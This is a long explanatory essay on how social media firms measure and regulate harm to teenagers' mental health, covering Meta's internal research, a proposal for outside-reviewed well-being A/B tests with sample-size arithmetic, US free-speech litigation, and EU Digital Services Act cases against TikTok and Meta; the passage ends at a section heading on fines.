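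Meta adopted some milder measures. It published well-being guides in the app, added a way to report posts about eating disorders, and began warning people who were about to post a hurtful comment. Stone said in 2023 that surveys like Béjar's had led to such features. In one test, staff told users that something they had posted had upset people, and many chose to delete it.

Instagram also tested hiding the number of likes on posts, because teenagers had said in focus groups that the counts made them anxious. Staff found no change in overall well-being. This was better evidence than any of the surveys because it came from an experiment. Hiding the counts was harmless, and Instagram made it an option in May 2021 because executives had told Zuckerberg that it would make the company look good.

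Instagram's "Take a Break" tool prompts people to stop after they have used the app for a while, but only if they switch it on. Only two teenagers in a thousand did, so the tool did almost nothing for teenagers and barely affected Meta's business. In *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that a former data scientist told jurors Meta had rejected a proposal to switch the tool on by default because of the effect on its core measures. Zuckerberg had limited repairs to the News Feed on similar grounds in 2020.

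### After the leak

Haugen gave the documents to The Wall Street Journal, which began publishing its findings on 13 September 2021 and reported on the Instagram research the next day. Within two weeks Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. At the Senate hearing in October, Haugen argued that the public could not judge Facebook's products while only the company could see its research. Zuckerberg replied that a company determined to ignore research would not have built such a large research programme, and warned that such attacks could persuade other firms to stop doing this research.

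The researchers were angry about the annotations. The researcher who wrote the 2019 surveys of negative experiences on Instagram told colleagues that executives were "absolutely throwing us under the bus", and the one who wrote the teenage survey complained that the notes made it sound as if she had been guessing. Most of the statistical criticisms were correct. But Meta had employed the researchers, used their work to choose priorities, and published its long list of their errors only once outsiders could read the research. Another employee asked privately why the company found it so hard to take responsibility for bad experiences it could do more to limit.

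Meta continued its research more cautiously. In 2023 it began following 4,000 American teenagers through a school year, after senior managers settled a dispute involving the company's lawyers. One employee did not want a catchy acronym for the project because that would make it sound more interesting if it leaked. In early results, 28% of the teenagers reported difficulty controlling their use. Following the same people over time can show whether heavy use tends to come before or after distress, but it cannot rule out other causes.

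Some former staff say that Meta's lawyers blocked research altogether. Savage (2025), who had led research on young users of Meta's virtual-reality headsets, told senators in written answers that the legal team had prevented her from doing original research on harm to children. She used public app reviews instead, in which parents and users described what had happened. Meta said reviews were not a reliable guide to users' ages. Savage replied that she had used them to learn what kinds of harm children were suffering, and had proposed a separate project on checking ages.

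Meta called the wider allegations a false narrative built from a few examples, and said that it had approved nearly 180 studies on subjects including youth safety and well-being in its virtual-reality division since 2022. Both accounts could be true, because a firm can approve 180 studies and still refuse the one most likely to embarrass it. The number of approvals does not show which questions staff had to drop. A list of the proposals that Meta rejected, with reasons, would help settle this. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that, according to unredacted court documents, Meta turned down internal efforts to study teenagers' health and set a goal of getting academics to "disavow" Haidt.

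### Who decided how much harm was too much?

Meta chose the measures and ran the studies, sometimes with a contractor such as Nielsen. Its control over the measures mattered a great deal, as its work on problematic use shows. The 2018 survey classed 3.1% of American Facebook users as having a severe problem and 55% as having a mild one. Meta published only the 3.1%, as an upper bound on problematic use. In 2019 its researchers revised the questions to follow the usual format of mental health questionnaires, surveyed 42,000 people in several countries, and put problematic use at 12.5%. The two surveys covered different groups, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but a fourfold gap is too large for a firm to choose between them in private.

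The results went to staff and some executives. Outsiders saw them only when Haugen leaked them, Béjar testified or a court forced Meta to hand them over. Even then, outsiders usually got isolated slides, which made it easy for critics to exaggerate the findings and for Meta to dismiss them.

Meta did not have to act on any of its findings. Public pressure stopped the children's version of Instagram, and the research has since become evidence in court, where lawyers for 29 states have accused Meta of covering it up (Kerr, 2026, *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*). Both consequences came years after the studies and depended on someone getting hold of the documents.

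Nobody defined what level of any of these harms would be unacceptable. When lawyers questioned Zuckerberg about the 3.1%, he agreed that 3% of billions of people is "a lot of people". He did not have to say how many would be too many, because no law or regulator had ever required Meta to keep the number below a limit.

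## A proposal to test product changes for effects on health

In June 2023 Nathaniel Lubin, who had directed digital strategy in Barack Obama's White House, and Thomas Krendl Gilbert, an AI ethics researcher, proposed a way to set and enforce limits on the harm platforms do. *Accountability Infrastructure* suggests that platform firms add well-being measures to the A/B tests they already run. The firms would not choose the measures, and outsiders would check the results. If a change to a product harmed a group of users by more than the permitted amount, the firm would have to fix the change or withdraw it.

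### The precedent of cholera

The proposal is modeled on the nineteenth-century fight against epidemics. When cholera broke out in London in 1854, many health reformers still blamed miasma, the foul air given off by rotting matter. The physician John Snow traced infections to a water pump on Broad Street. He had learned enough about how cholera spread for the authorities to act, even though he did not know what organism caused it.

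London adopted a good public health policy before it had a good theory of disease. In the summer of 1858 the Thames stank so badly that the city commissioned a modern sewer system, which Joseph Bazalgette designed to carry waste far enough downstream that it would not flow back into the water supply. Many supporters mainly wanted to get rid of the smell, and germ theory did not fully replace miasma theory until around 1900.

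Lubin and Gilbert compare posts to water, apps to pumps, and the feedback between users and ranking software to the risk of infection. They conclude that regulators should worry less about individual posts and more about how platforms spread them. They also think regulators can act before scientists agree on exactly how social media harms people, as long as someone can measure whether it does.

Victorian officials could count deaths, and everyone agreed that fewer was better. Depression is harder to define and has many causes. But a platform can decide at random who gets which version of a product, so a firm could have better evidence than Snow, who had to work with whatever differences in water supply he could find.

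### Three feedback loops

A video app's software picks a clip, records whether the user watches it, and uses the response to pick the next one. Lubin and Gilbert describe three feedback loops around this process:

- In the *experience* loop, the firm studies how people respond to the product and adjusts it, mostly to keep them using it. Every large platform does this.
- The *standards* loop runs through the platform's effects on whole groups of people. It already operates, but hardly anyone measures it. For example, teenagers who compare themselves with more popular classmates may become unhappy and then spend more time in the app. The software would treat whatever made them unhappy as a success.
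- The *goals* loop is missing. It would set a limit on harm to a group, measure the harm regularly, and force a change when the harm passed the limit. Until then the firm could pursue growth however it liked.

A measure must meet three requirements to work in the goals loop. It must be *actionable*, meaning that product teams get the results while they are still deciding what to launch. It must be *critical*, meaning that it concerns a compelling public interest and a well-defined group, such as depression among teenage girls. It must also be *comparable* across features and products. Meta's measures of problematic use, which gave 3.1% in one survey and 12.5% in the next, would have failed the last requirement.

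Lubin and Gilbert would start with mental health and social trust. They would prefer a body of experts to choose the questions, but they suggest some that researchers have used for years. The PHQ-2 asks how often in the past two weeks a person has felt down, depressed or hopeless, and how often they have had little interest or pleasure in doing things. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and doctors usually look further into a total of 3 or more. The GAD-2 screens for anxiety in the same way, with one question about feeling nervous and another about being unable to control worrying. The general trust question asks whether most people can be trusted or whether "you can't be too careful".

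Lubin and Gilbert consider both depression and trust apolitical subjects. This is easier to accept for depression, because someone who learns about a real fraud ought to become less trusting. They had seen a version of this problem in experiments that one of them ran during the pandemic. Videos of nurses describing emergency wards persuaded people to take Covid seriously but also made them less trusting, probably because the nurses were describing other people's bad behaviour. Later videos about people who had helped were still persuasive and reduced trust less. Lubin and Gilbert thought even the first videos were worth showing, though a rule based only on trust would have excluded them.

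### How a test would work

Suppose the managers of a video app want to show teenagers how their follower counts rank among their friends'. Under the proposal, a test might go like this:

1. A body outside the firm identifies the group at risk. Research that Lubin and Gilbert cite found the largest effects of social media at ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys, so the body chooses users aged 13 to 15.
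2. The same body chooses the PHQ-2 as the measure and decides how much worse the scores may get.
3. The firm shows the rankings to a randomly chosen half of the test group. A few weeks later it surveys both halves, or arms.
4. Analysts compare the arms. The average score is 1.50 without the rankings and 1.53 with them.
5. Reviewers with no financial interest in the result, probably from universities or non-profits, check the data on the firm's own systems and publish a summary that identifies nobody.
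6. If the difference exceeds the limit, the firm drops the rankings, or changes them and tests again. If the firm does neither, the body can escalate the matter.

Even a difference of 0.03 points can affect many teenagers. It is equivalent to three in every hundred scoring one point higher, or 0.02 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 1.5 points. If a fifth of teenagers would have scored 3 or more anyway, a shift of that size would raise roughly another 0.6% of all teenagers to 3 or more, or over 50,000 in a population of ten million.

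Lubin and Gilbert insist that somebody must decide in advance how large an effect should trigger action, but they do not suggest a number. They expect most products to pass easily, which implies a fairly generous limit. A legislature or agency that adopted the proposal would still have to set the limit itself, which is the most contentious decision.

Firms could test a major launch on its own, a team's changes in quarterly batches, or the whole product against a holdout group. In the last two cases, only the combined effect would have to stay within the limit, so a team could keep a slightly harmful feature if its other changes offset the harm. If the whole product failed its test, the firm would return to the last version that had passed.

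The requirements would also increase with a product's number of users. A product with one million monthly users would need only a plan for measuring harm, and one with ten million would have to collect data. Enforceable assessments would begin at 50 million users and take place every quarter, then every month once the product reached 100 million. They could apply to Netflix's recommendations and to chatbots built into search engines, as well as to social media.

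### How many people a test needs

The number of respondents depends mainly on the size of the effect that the test has to detect. Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when a change has no effect, which they call 5% significance. They also want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size, which they call 80% power. With two equal arms, the number of respondents needed in each arm is about

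n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.68 ÷ d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. Because the formula squares d, an effect half as large takes four times as many people to detect.

| What the test must detect | Effect (standard deviations) | Respondents per arm | Invitations per arm if 5% respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change | 0.02 | 39,200 | 784,000 |
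| The same change in a group that makes up 2% of respondents | 0.02 | 1,960,000 | 39,200,000 |
| One smaller change | 0.01 | 156,800 | 3,136,000 |
| Twenty smaller changes together | 0.2 | 392 | 7,840 |

The test of follower rankings would need the numbers in the first row, which come to nearly 1.6 million invitations for the two arms. Instagram could easily send that many. A platform with ten million users could run only six such tests before it had to invite anyone twice.

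Effects on small groups are much harder to detect. If the people at risk make up 2% of respondents, a general survey needs 1.96 million respondents in each arm to find 39,200 of them. If the firm knows who they are, it can invite only them and again needs just 784,000 invitations per arm. But a firm may know its users' ages without knowing who has had an eating disorder, and many people would not want it to find out.

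Lubin and Gilbert accept that many relevant groups will be too small to measure. They suggest using statistical models that estimate the effect on a small group partly from the results for similar groups. These models tend to pull each estimate towards the average, so they work worst when a change affects a small group very differently from everybody else.

The last two rows of the table show why a holdout group matters. Suppose a firm makes twenty changes in a year, each worsening scores by 0.01. Separate tests with 39,200 people per arm would miss about fourteen of the twenty. But if the effects add up to 0.2, a comparison between the holdout group and everyone else could detect the total with 392 respondents per arm.

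A total of 0.2 is probably too high for the average user, since people who gave up Facebook for six weeks in 2020 improved by only 0.06. The argument for holdout groups is just as strong with more realistic numbers. Twenty changes with effects of 0.002 each would add up to 0.04, the improvement from giving up Instagram in the same experiment. Detecting the effect of one change would take 3.9 million respondents per arm, while detecting the combined effect of all twenty would take 9,800.

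A holdout group cannot show which of the twenty changes caused harm, so returning to the old version would undo the good changes along with the bad. It also cannot show how harmful the old version was. If a platform was already making teenagers unhappy when testing began, it could pass every test by not getting worse. To measure the harm a platform already does, researchers still need experiments in which people stop using it, or tests of versions without long-established features.

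### What the surveys could miss

Most people ignore surveys, and those who answer may be unusual. Reason's *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (2025) raises this problem with the 2020 experiment, which was completed by fewer than 1% of the people invited. Answering two questions is much easier than giving up Instagram, but a 5% response rate would still leave out 95% of people. If the same kinds of people answer in both arms, the comparison is fair for them but may be wrong for everyone else.

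The error would be more serious if the change itself affected who answered. If follower rankings made the unhappiest teenagers close the app before the survey appeared, those who remained would look happier, and a harmful feature could pass. Reviewers can check for this by comparing response rates between the arms. With 784,000 invitations in each arm, even a difference as small as 5.0% versus 4.9% would be unlikely to arise by chance. The firm could also email the survey to people who had stopped using the app.

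Users in one arm can affect users in the other. For example, teenagers who have a feature may keep awake friends who don't. Firms can reduce this problem by giving whole schools or towns the same version, but this requires more people because schoolmates tend to resemble each other. If 50 students per school respond and scores within a school have a correlation of only 0.02, the required number roughly doubles, to about 78,000 respondents in each arm, spread across 1,550 schools. That is feasible for a large platform, and Lubin and Gilbert note that firms often launch products in a few places first.

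Even this design would not capture how social media has changed teenage life as a whole. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* points out that critics are mainly concerned with mass adoption, which may harm even teenagers who don't use social media. If every party is now organised on Instagram, an experiment within Instagram cannot measure how that affects a girl without an account. A firm could use the proposed tests to decide whether to launch a feature, but they would not settle whether social media caused the decline in teenagers' mental health.

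A test that lasts a few weeks can miss slow harms such as depression, which may take months to develop. In a later paper, *Social Media Harm Abatement*, Lubin, Liu and colleagues (2025) accept that ordinary health measures may not respond to short-term changes in a platform's design. They would use A/B tests mainly for effects that appear sooner, such as lost sleep, bullying or feeling worse after seeing other people's posts. Outside researchers would follow users for longer and ask about depression.

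This is a sensible change, but it means relying on early signs to predict later illness. A product team might then learn to improve the signs without improving anyone's health, much as Facebook optimized its ranking for comments to the detriment of friendly contact. The long-term surveys would be needed to check from time to time that the early signs still predicted depression.

The tests would also produce false alarms. Lubin and colleagues write that large technology companies make thousands of product changes in parallel. If a firm tested 200 harmless changes at 5% significance, about ten would appear to have an effect by chance, and about five of those would look harmful. A much stricter threshold could keep the chance of even one false alarm among the 200 tests to about 5%, but the firm would then need roughly 101,000 respondents per arm instead of 39,200.

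Repeating the tests that showed harm is cheaper. Only about one in 1,600 harmless changes would look harmful in both tests. But a test with 80% power misses a fifth of real effects of the chosen size, so requiring two bad results would let through more than a third of the changes that did that much harm.

A firm would also have an incentive to survey too few people, since a small test rarely detects harm. The regulator could remove this incentive by making the firm show that any harm was smaller than the limit. Some drug trials similarly have to show that a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an old one. If the limit were 0.02 and the change had no effect, the firm would again need about 39,200 respondents in each arm for an 80% chance of passing, and a smaller survey would lower that chance.

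### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook experimented on 689,003 users without telling them. It hid some positive posts from one group's News Feeds and some negative posts from another's. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own posts and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations, a difference of one positive word in a thousand. The experiment measured what people wrote, which may differ from how they felt.

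A Facebook researcher and two academics published the results in 2014. Many people were furious that Facebook had tried to alter users' moods without asking them. Facebook relied on the general terms users accept when they join as consent, though few people would regard that as agreeing to a psychology experiment. *A Call for a Public Health Agenda for Social Media Research* traces a lasting backlash against the company to this study.

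Lubin and Gilbert had used the experiment as an example of structural harm in a 2022 conference poster, *Accountability Infrastructure for Recommender Systems*, but their proposal depends on similar experiments. Users would know that they might be contributing to evaluations, but not what a particular test was about or which version they had. If they knew, their expectations could influence their answers, as Meta said had happened in Project Mercury.

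The best defence of the proposal is that the firm would run the experiment anyway. Teenagers would see follower rankings in an A/B test whether or not anyone asked about their mood, and asking makes it more likely that someone will notice harm. The 2014 backlash against Facebook's experiment did not stop platforms from testing changes on people without specific consent, but it may have taught firms to publish less, since the public only learned of the experiment because the researchers published it.

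This defence works less well once a firm has reason to think a change is harmful. Continuing the test to get a more precise answer would then expose teenagers to a suspected harm for the sake of research. Medical trials often have an independent board that can stop them early, and a platform test would need something similar. The firm would also have to decide how to respond when a 14-year-old reports feeling hopeless nearly every day. It could at least show every respondent where to find help.

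Scholars have only begun to work out such rules. Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues argue in *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* (2023) that the ethics of these tests have received too little attention, and they propose a framework for governing them. Lubin and colleagues concede that platforms' routine experiments follow very different standards from the ones university ethics boards use, and that academics might find it hard to take part. For now, they would give outside researchers only the individual data that an audit requires.

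### Free speech

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. Platforms argue that choosing and ordering posts is editorial judgement, and that laws forcing them to report on it compel them to speak.

Lubin and Gilbert designed the proposal with this objection in mind. A PHQ-2 score does not depend on anybody's opinions, whereas a moderation rule requires someone to judge what people say. The limits would take effect only after a test had shown harm to a group, and the firm could decide how to repair the product. They add that firms could adopt the system voluntarily, that other countries could require it, and that an American law could require only reports and rely on public pressure to make firms act on them.

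Their argument supports the limits better than the tests. A court might accept that a state can restrict a feature that has demonstrably made teenagers depressed. But the state would have to make every large platform run tests before anyone had shown that the platform caused harm. Platforms could object that the state has no evidence to justify requiring the tests, even though the tests are meant to produce that evidence.

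Several rulings suggest the objection is serious. Lubin and colleagues note that courts have provisionally blocked laws requiring firms to assess risks to children's privacy or to report on content moderation. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked part of a Colorado law requiring platforms to tell minors about the health effects of social media, according to Mealey's *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (2025). NetChoice, a trade association for technology firms, brought the case.

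Limits on products have had mixed results. NetChoice won a preliminary injunction against Arkansas's Act 901, which made platforms liable for certain harmful effects on users (*Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025)). Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that the act banned features that platforms know can be harmful, and that the judge found it would probably prohibit too much protected speech. Such a law can also discourage research, because a firm that never tests a feature can more plausibly say it did not know the feature was harmful.

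A federal judge in California reached a different result in August 2026. *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026) denied requests by TikTok, Meta and YouTube to block parts of the state's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, which restricts the feeds that platforms may show to minors. The decision supports the last step of Lubin and Gilbert's procedure more than the earlier ones, because it concerned restrictions on a product, not compulsory research.

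None of these laws required what the proposal would. American courts tend to be more tolerant of laws that require purely factual disclosures, and a survey average is a fact about a product, whereas a risk assessment or a health warning usually involves somebody's opinion. A testing requirement might therefore survive a legal challenge, but a firm could argue that the choice of questions already implies an opinion about what its product does.

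Minnesota has come closest to such a requirement. The Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) obliges platforms to publish a description and the results of every product experiment on 1,000 or more users. The results must cover whether people saw or engaged with content that they considered low in quality, that went against their stated preferences, or that broke the platform's rules, but they need not cover well-being. Platforms must also publish how many notifications they send during each hour of the night, which could help researchers who study sleep.

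The law took effect on 1 July 2025, and NetChoice sued, arguing that it "weaponizes transparency to compel speech" (MLex's *NetChoice sues Minnesota over social media disclosure law* (2025)). In 2026 the Minnesota Legislature amended the section, effective July 2027, but kept the clause on experiments. If that clause survives in court, the state could bring the law much closer to the proposal by adding a well-being measure to the list of required results, though the law would still lack independent reviewers and a limit on harm.

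### A version for the courts

No platform is known to have adopted the whole procedure. Instagram came close when it tested hiding like counts and measured users' well-being, but it chose the measure itself and no outsider had to approve the result. Many American states and school districts were already suing platforms, so Lubin and colleagues rewrote the proposal in 2025 as something a judge could order or the parties could agree to in a settlement.

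A settlement largely avoids the free-speech problem because the firm consents to it. In their 1998 settlement with the states, cigarette makers accepted marketing restrictions similar to ones that courts had struck down when states imposed them by law.

In the 2025 version, the firm would give a holdout group only the updates that it would be unethical to withhold, probably for six or twelve months. It would also measure harm in its experiments. Court-appointed researchers would see the results, along with the goals that managers had set for their teams. They could then tell whether a team had launched a feature because it increased use, despite evidence of harm.

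Outside the firm, the same researchers would repeatedly survey large numbers of users of several platforms. They would ask many of the same questions as the firm, so that each set of results could be checked against the other. If a firm reported little bullying but its users told the researchers the opposite, the firm would have to explain the difference. Because people would volunteer for these surveys, the researchers could ask about sensitive matters with proper consent.

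Lubin and colleagues also want separate results for the heaviest users, perhaps the top 1% or 0.1%. On a platform with 100 million users, the top 0.1% is 100,000 people. If 5% of them responded, even an equal split between two versions would leave only 2,500 people in each, enough to detect an effect of about 0.08 standard deviations but not 0.02. The test would therefore be least sensitive for the users most likely to be harmed, unless the researchers persuaded far more of them to respond.

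Three of the ten authors, including Lubin, were advising a state attorney general in social media litigation, and another had received research funding from Google. Some of their colleagues continued the work in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Framework for Remedy* (2025), which draws on a review of nearly 100 settlements and other legal remedies in fields including technology, gambling and public health.

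Moving the proposal into court makes it easier to enforce but changes who sets the standard. Lubin and Gilbert wanted the choice of measures to reflect the will of the people affected. In a settlement, lawyers for the two sides negotiate the terms, often in private, and outside experts have little chance to point out mistakes. Lubin and colleagues cite the opioid cases as a warning. Critics blamed a settlement meant to reduce addiction for making it harder to obtain medicines that treat addiction.

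## The European Union's Digital Services Act

American courts have made it hard for states to require platforms to study the harm they do. The European Union (EU) has required the largest platforms to do so since 2023. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) obliges them to assess the risks of their services every year. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can investigate and fine a firm that it thinks has done this badly. Britain's Online Safety Act imposes related duties.

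*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for enforcement, as saying that the Act "makes platforms responsible for the effects they can have on their users". The Act also makes platforms accountable, since a public body can judge and punish their conduct. But it lets each firm decide how to assess its effects, and it sets no limit on those effects.

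The strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. In November 2026 the European Commission listed 28 such services, including TikTok, Instagram, Wikipedia and several online shops. The Commission had added ChatGPT to the list in August, as a search engine.

### From self-assessment to a fine

Suppose the video app has 60 million users in the EU, and its managers want clips to play automatically late at night. Article 34 of the Act requires the firm to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks from the design or use of its service. Some of these risks concern illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public security. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) quotes the passage most relevant to teenagers' sleep, which covers threats to public health and to the protection of children, as well as serious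 harm to someone's physical and mental health.

Lost sleep would plausibly count, but the Act does not define how much is serious or require any particular method of finding out whether the app caused it.

The firm must repeat its assessment at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. The night-time clips might well be such a feature. Article 35 requires the firm to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. It could change its ranking software, give parents more control or drop the feature. The firm makes the first choice, but it needs evidence about what happens to users to show that its choice was effective.

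Under Article 37, an outside auditor checks every year whether the firm has met its duties. The firm chooses and pays the auditor. To limit conflicts of interest, the auditor must not have sold the firm other services on the same matters in the previous year, must not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and must not accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the firm has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not.

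The firm sends its risk assessment to the Commission when it finishes it, but publishes it only after the audit and may remove confidential passages. The first platforms had to complete their assessments in August 2023, and most became public only in November 2024. Article 40 separately allows approved researchers to access the firm's data.

The Commission can step in at any stage. It usually begins by requesting information, and Article 74 allows a fine of up to 1% of annual turnover for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Facebook's answer of just "No" to American senators in 2020 would have been riskier under this rule. If the Commission opens formal proceedings, it can issue preliminary findings, which the firm may contest. The firm may then offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Otherwise the Commission can find that the firm has broken the Act and fine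 it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Stokel-Walker notes that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make its maximum fine about $11 billion.

### TikTok Lite

In April 2024 TikTok released an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users could collect points for watching videos, liking posts, following accounts and inviting friends, then exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. The rewards programme was meant for adults, but the Commission doubted that TikTok could keep children out. It also suspected that the rewards would encourage compulsive use, and believed that TikTok had launched the programme without first assessing these risks.

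The case then moved quickly:

- On 17 April the Commission asked TikTok for information, including its risk assessment.
- On 22 April it opened formal proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards.
- On 24 April TikTok suspended them itself.
- On 5 August the Commission accepted TikTok's binding commitments to withdraw the programme from the EU for good and not to launch another that would get round the withdrawal.

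The case took 105 days from the opening of proceedings, partly because the alleged breach was simple. The Commission only had to ask for a document that should have existed before the launch, without proving that the rewards caused compulsive behaviour. TikTok also had little to lose, since it had offered the rewards for only a few weeks and in two countries. The Commission imposed no fine and made no finding that TikTok had broken the law.

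Nobody learned how the rewards affected people. TikTok could have offered them to a random half of the new app's adult users and compared how late at night the two halves were watching. The Act did not require such a test, and the Commission had reasonable grounds for stopping the programme without one. But the next firm that wants to pay people to watch videos will know only that the Commission disapproves, not how much harm the rewards did or how much a milder version would reduce it.

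### What firms put in their assessments

If TikTok had sent a poor assessment on time, the Commission would have had to argue about its quality, which takes much longer, as it did with TikTok's later assessments.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok's 2025 risk assessment treats "Concentrated Content", the company's term for a stream of similar videos that each follow its rules but may do harm when someone watches many of them. For example, a teenager who lingers on one clip about dieting might then get dozens more. TikTok accepts in the assessment that its recommendations can narrow what people see in this way, and that the repetition can damage their well-being.

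TikTok combined this risk with several others, including excessive use, social comparison and, for minors, dangerous challenges. It rated the severity of the category as a whole "Medium-High" and the probability "Likely", which made the risk "Medium-High" before precautions and "Medium" after them.

Isola found too little information to reconstruct these ratings, although they resemble measurements. TikTok did not explain how often its software followed one video with similar ones, whether the videos became more extreme, or whether the sequence kept people watching for longer. The single rating also covers both the 14-year-old with the dieting clips and an adult who scrolls for too long at lunch. TikTok could still report "Medium" after making matters much worse for the teenager and slightly better for the adult.

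The main precaution is software that TikTok calls dispersion models, which are meant to limit how many similar videos a user sees. TikTok did not disclose how much repetition it allows. To support the lower rating after precautions, it cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok permits, so the number of removals does not show whether users still see too many videos on the same sad theme.

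TikTok judged the tools it offers users by how many people had adopted them. In March 2025, one such count was about 2.6 million people, or roughly 2% of TikTok's users in the EU. Low adoption can show that a tool does little, as with Instagram's "Take a Break", but high adoption would not show that a tool works, because people can switch on a bedtime reminder and then ignore it.

The Commission has found similar weaknesses in assessments by firms other than TikTok. It decided that the online shop Temu had relied on general information about its industry instead of evidence about its own service. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, criticised Meta's assessments of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had identified the risk, but the Commission found that the risk remained largely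 unchanged across the company's first four yearly reports.

The audits are unlikely to fill the gap. An audit report must describe what the auditor examined, give an opinion on whether the firm complied with its duties, and recommend improvements where it did not. The detailed rules, published on EUR-Lex, require "a reasonable level of assurance", an accounting term for high but not complete confidence. That requirement makes sense for a duty such as keeping a public archive of advertisements, which an auditor can open and search. But no accepted standard exists for a diligent assessment of harm to teenagers' mental health. An auditor may confirm that TikTok applied its own scoring method correctly without knowing whether "Medium" was the right rating.

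Lubin and Gilbert (2023) predicted much of this in *How to Assess Platform Impact on Mental Health and Civic Norms*, before any firm had filed an assessment. They were optimistic about the rules on illegal content, but thought most systemic harm would be very hard to identify unless regulators specified what firms had to measure.

### A safeguard that TikTok withheld

TikTok could measure the effect of its main precaution. In 2021, it changed its algorithm in the United States to stop users from being flooded with harmful content, but kept 10% of American users, about 15 million people, on the old version. According to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*, it did this to measure the effect on engagement.

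This was the kind of holdout group that Lubin and Gilbert recommend, but TikTok used it to answer a commercial question. With a short survey, TikTok could also have learned whether the safer version improved people's mood or sleep.

The group included a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide in February 2022. According to TikTok's internal report, quoted in a letter that the US Senate published, its protections "did not take effect on this user by design". TikTok reviewed the 7,563 videos he had viewed in his last two weeks and found that 73% contained themes such as sadness or personal struggles. Nobody can establish from one case whether the safer version would have saved him. Carville (2026) reports that two senators called the decision to run the test "depraved" and demanded an explanation.

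TikTok already had reason to believe that the old version was worse, and the size of the group made the test even harder to justify. A test needs 39,200 people per arm to detect a small effect on well-being, and this group was about 380 times that size. A test of rare outcomes needs many more people, but even that kind of test should have had an independent board with the power to stop it.

### Addictive design and rabbit holes

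The Commission opened its main investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and another of Meta's Facebook and Instagram that May. Both covered features that encourage people to keep watching, such as autoplay, push notifications and infinite scroll, which loads more posts whenever the user nears the end. The Commission took about two years to reach preliminary findings against TikTok and 26 months to reach them against Meta.

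The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) first alleges that TikTok ignored signs of compulsive use in its own data, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also thought that users could dismiss TikTok's screen-time reminders too easily and that its parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) makes most of the same points about Meta.

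The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks, and make its recommendations less dependent on engagement. It wants TikTok to make similar changes, including breaks during the night.

Night-time use is a sensible indicator because platforms already record it and it is closely related to sleep. But it only measures how common late-night use is. To measure the effect of infinite scroll, TikTok would have to switch it off for a random group and see whether fewer of them were still watching at one in the morning than users who kept it. The Commission has not described such a test in its criticism of the old design or its plans for the new one.

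A third set of findings, on 6 November 2026, concerned "rabbit holes", the Commission's name for the sequences of similar videos that Isola examined. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators used TikTok's own documents and data, and asked psychologists, psychiatrists and design specialists to help them examine about 20,000 videos. They deliberately focused on videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including ones about what people eat in a day.

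The investigators concluded that TikTok's dispersion software was ineffective. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of signals such as how long they watch. One official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

The official was right about exposure. An investigator can open an account, watch a few sad videos and count the sad videos that follow. This count is far better evidence than TikTok's figures on removals, because it measures what dispersion is supposed to prevent. It does not measure how the videos affect people, so the Commission relies on scientific research and expert opinion for that. The Commission has also kept its methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for the tests. That is a good reason, but the secrecy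 also prevents other researchers from checking the tests, although TikTok can examine the evidence in the Commission's file.

TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the finding against Meta contestable and attributes the Commission's decision partly to its symbolic value. Article 35 requires effective measures against risks but does not ban infinite scroll, so the Commission will struggle to insist on its own measure if Meta can show that another works as well.

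Campaigners have the opposite complaint. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts the November findings as the fifth against TikTok and notes that none has yet had far-reaching consequences. Two concerned transparency duties, and another, in July 2026, concerned minors' accounts. By 6 November the Commission had made no final decision on addictive design against either TikTok or Meta. TikTok users who were 14 when the investigation began are now 16 or 17, and the app still has infinite scroll.

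### The first fines

The Commission's first three fines under the Act all concerned matters that an outsider could check more easily than well-being.

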